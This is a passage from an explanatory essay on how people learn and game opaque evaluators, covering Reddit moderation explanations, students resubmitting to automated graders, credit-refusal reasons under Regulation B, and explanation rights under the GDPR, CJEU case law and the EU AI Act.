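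Lenders commonly keep the rule secret and refit it as borrowers adapt. Björkegren and colleagues designed a simulation to show how badly this can go. The weight on one easily changed feature went from 3.01 to −0.02 and back to 3.01 as people responded to each new version, so a borrower who had correctly learned one version would have been wrong about the next.

### Explanations for removed posts

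Far more people have posts removed than take part in experiments, and the records are often public. On Reddit, where communities set their own rules, moderators remove about a fifth of all posts and explain only some of the removals. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) uses a sample of 32 million posts to compare users who received an explanation with those who didn't. Users who received explanations had lower odds of another removal, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

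Reddit's bots mostly apply conditions that moderators have written, so this evidence is about explanations in general, not learned evaluators. It is unclear whether the explanations caused the improvement. Moderators may be more likely to explain a removal when the mistake is easy to fix, such as a missing label in the title. Communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules. And people who leave after a removal have no later posts that could be removed.

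*Who, Why, and How* (2026) examines nearly 11.8 million explanations, 86% of them written by bots. About 55% of the bots' explanations concerned the author's account, compared with 15% of those that moderators sent from their personal accounts. Violations of a community's rules or scope made up 8% of the bots' explanations and 26% of the moderators'. If a community rejects a post because the account is too new, the author can't solve the problem by writing a better post. A simple comparison of bots and moderators would therefore partly reflect differences in the problems they were explaining.

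Comparing a person's comments before and after a removal can mislead. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of the Reddit debate community ChangeMyView, points out that a user's removal rate before their first removal is always zero, so any later removal makes their behavior seem to have worsened. If the comparison instead starts with the comment that broke the rules, almost anyone will seem to improve, because most of their comments are acceptable.

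The study dealt with this by using the delay before moderators act. Some users keep commenting after they break a rule but before a moderator removes the offending comment. Comparing their comments before and after the removal separates the effect of the removal from whatever led them to break the rule. Removals reduced rule-breaking immediately afterwards, but the study found no evidence that they improved behaviour in other ways. In this community, a third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban, so users had a reason to be careful even if they hadn't understood what they did wrong.

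People can also learn from explanations addressed to others. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) used 85.5 million posts from two large Reddit communities to match users who saw someone else's removal explanation with similar users who saw none. Those who saw one later posted and interacted more. Matching can account only for differences the researchers measured, and people who read discussions closely may be more likely both to see explanations and to post. Posting more is also a poor measure of understanding, since it could reflect greater confidence that the moderators are fair.

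Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair, but this doesn't show that they understood the decision any better.

None of these studies assigned explanations at random, and none asked users to predict which of their next posts a moderator would remove. Removals may fall because users understand the rule, but they would also fall if users posted only the safest material without knowing where the limit is. People interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that moderation decisions often confuse users and may go unnoticed. Several said that platforms disclose little because they fear that bad actors will use the information. The Kenyan experiment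 gives that fear some support, but also shows that redesigning the rule can reduce the damage.

### Resubmitting to an automated grader

Students can often submit work to an automated grader, see the score within seconds and try again, so the trials described in the theory section take little time or effort. Some students use them to learn what the grader rewards instead of learning the subject. In 2020 The Verge reported on a 12-year-old in Los Angeles who got 50 out of 100 for a history answer marked by the school software Edgenuity. His mother looked at the model answers the software displayed and concluded that it was searching for keywords. He began to write two proper sentences followed by a string of relevant words, and got full marks.

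The boy understood the evaluator well, since he could predict that a list of words would pass. This one family's story shows that people can find a large flaw in a grader after only a few attempts if they also see good examples, but not how common this is.

Other students resubmit often without learning much. Karavirta, Korhonen and Malmi (2006) found a small group of these students when they grouped students by how they used resubmissions in exercises where they carried out algorithms by hand. A limit on attempts would discourage this trial and error, but would also give careful students fewer chances to test a theory.

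Submission records alone can't show whether a student's rising score comes from improvement, a flaw they found in the grader or better luck. If the grader's scores for identical work vary with a standard deviation of 5 points and the best score counts, a student who submits the same essay five times can expect to gain nearly 6 points. The students who resubmit most may also have started with lower scores or care more about their grades than the rest. The iRULER study dealt with some of these problems by having students revise an essay without feedback at the end, a step that ordinary course records don't include.

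### Reasons for refusing credit

Someone who is refused a loan usually can't resubmit as freely, so the reasons in the refusal letter matter more. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific main reasons for a refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. A lender can't just say that the applicant's credit score was too low. But the official commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, according to the commentary.

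Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons in several ways. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose the funder from the first section did this, and applications that just passed averaged 0.32 points for clarity, 0.18 for evidence and 0.10 for length. The rejected application earned 0.30, 0.12 and 0.16. The letter would therefore list evidence as the first reason and clarity as the second. It wouldn't mention length, although a longer application would have passed. The reasons would be true, but they depend on the comparison group as well as the scoring rule, and the applicant sees neither.

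The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in Europe a broader right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what this means in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that the company hadn't explained the assessment properly, but it was still unclear what a proper explanation would contain.

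The CJEU held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

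The funder could meet this last suggestion by writing that the application would have passed with a clarity score of 0.64, an evidence score of 0.467 or a length score of 0.90. This answers the applicant's most pressing question and also reveals the relative weights of the three scores. The increases needed are 0.04, 0.067 and 0.10, and in a weighted sum each weight is inversely proportional to the increase needed. The weights are therefore in the ratio 25 to 15 to 10, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if they add up to 1. With an opaque model, the same kind of letter would describe only the model's behavior near that one application, so someone with a very different application could learn little from it.

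The ruling sets a standard for what the company must communicate, and a court can apply it without testing whether customers can predict the next decision. The apartment-price experiment supports the court's doubts about complex formulas. But the experiment's two-feature formula helped people, so a short formula may sometimes be the most useful explanation a company could give.

Companies can still protect trade secrets. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that they can't withhold them from the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A court may therefore see details that the customer never does. This arrangement is better for checking that a system is lawful than for showing an applicant what to change.

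The right also depends on what counts as an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the CJEU held that producing a credit score counts as one if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. In such cases, an agency can't avoid the obligation by arguing that it only supplies the score and that the lender decides. The ruling did not settle how much the agency must explain, which the Austrian case then addressed.

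Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers certain decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system and have legal or similarly significant effects. High-risk systems include those that assess students' learning and most that score individuals' credit. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right can apply when a person makes the final decision using the system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

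The Act's original timetable brought Article 86 into effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it is hard to enforce without that definition, so its practical effect depends on when those rules apply.
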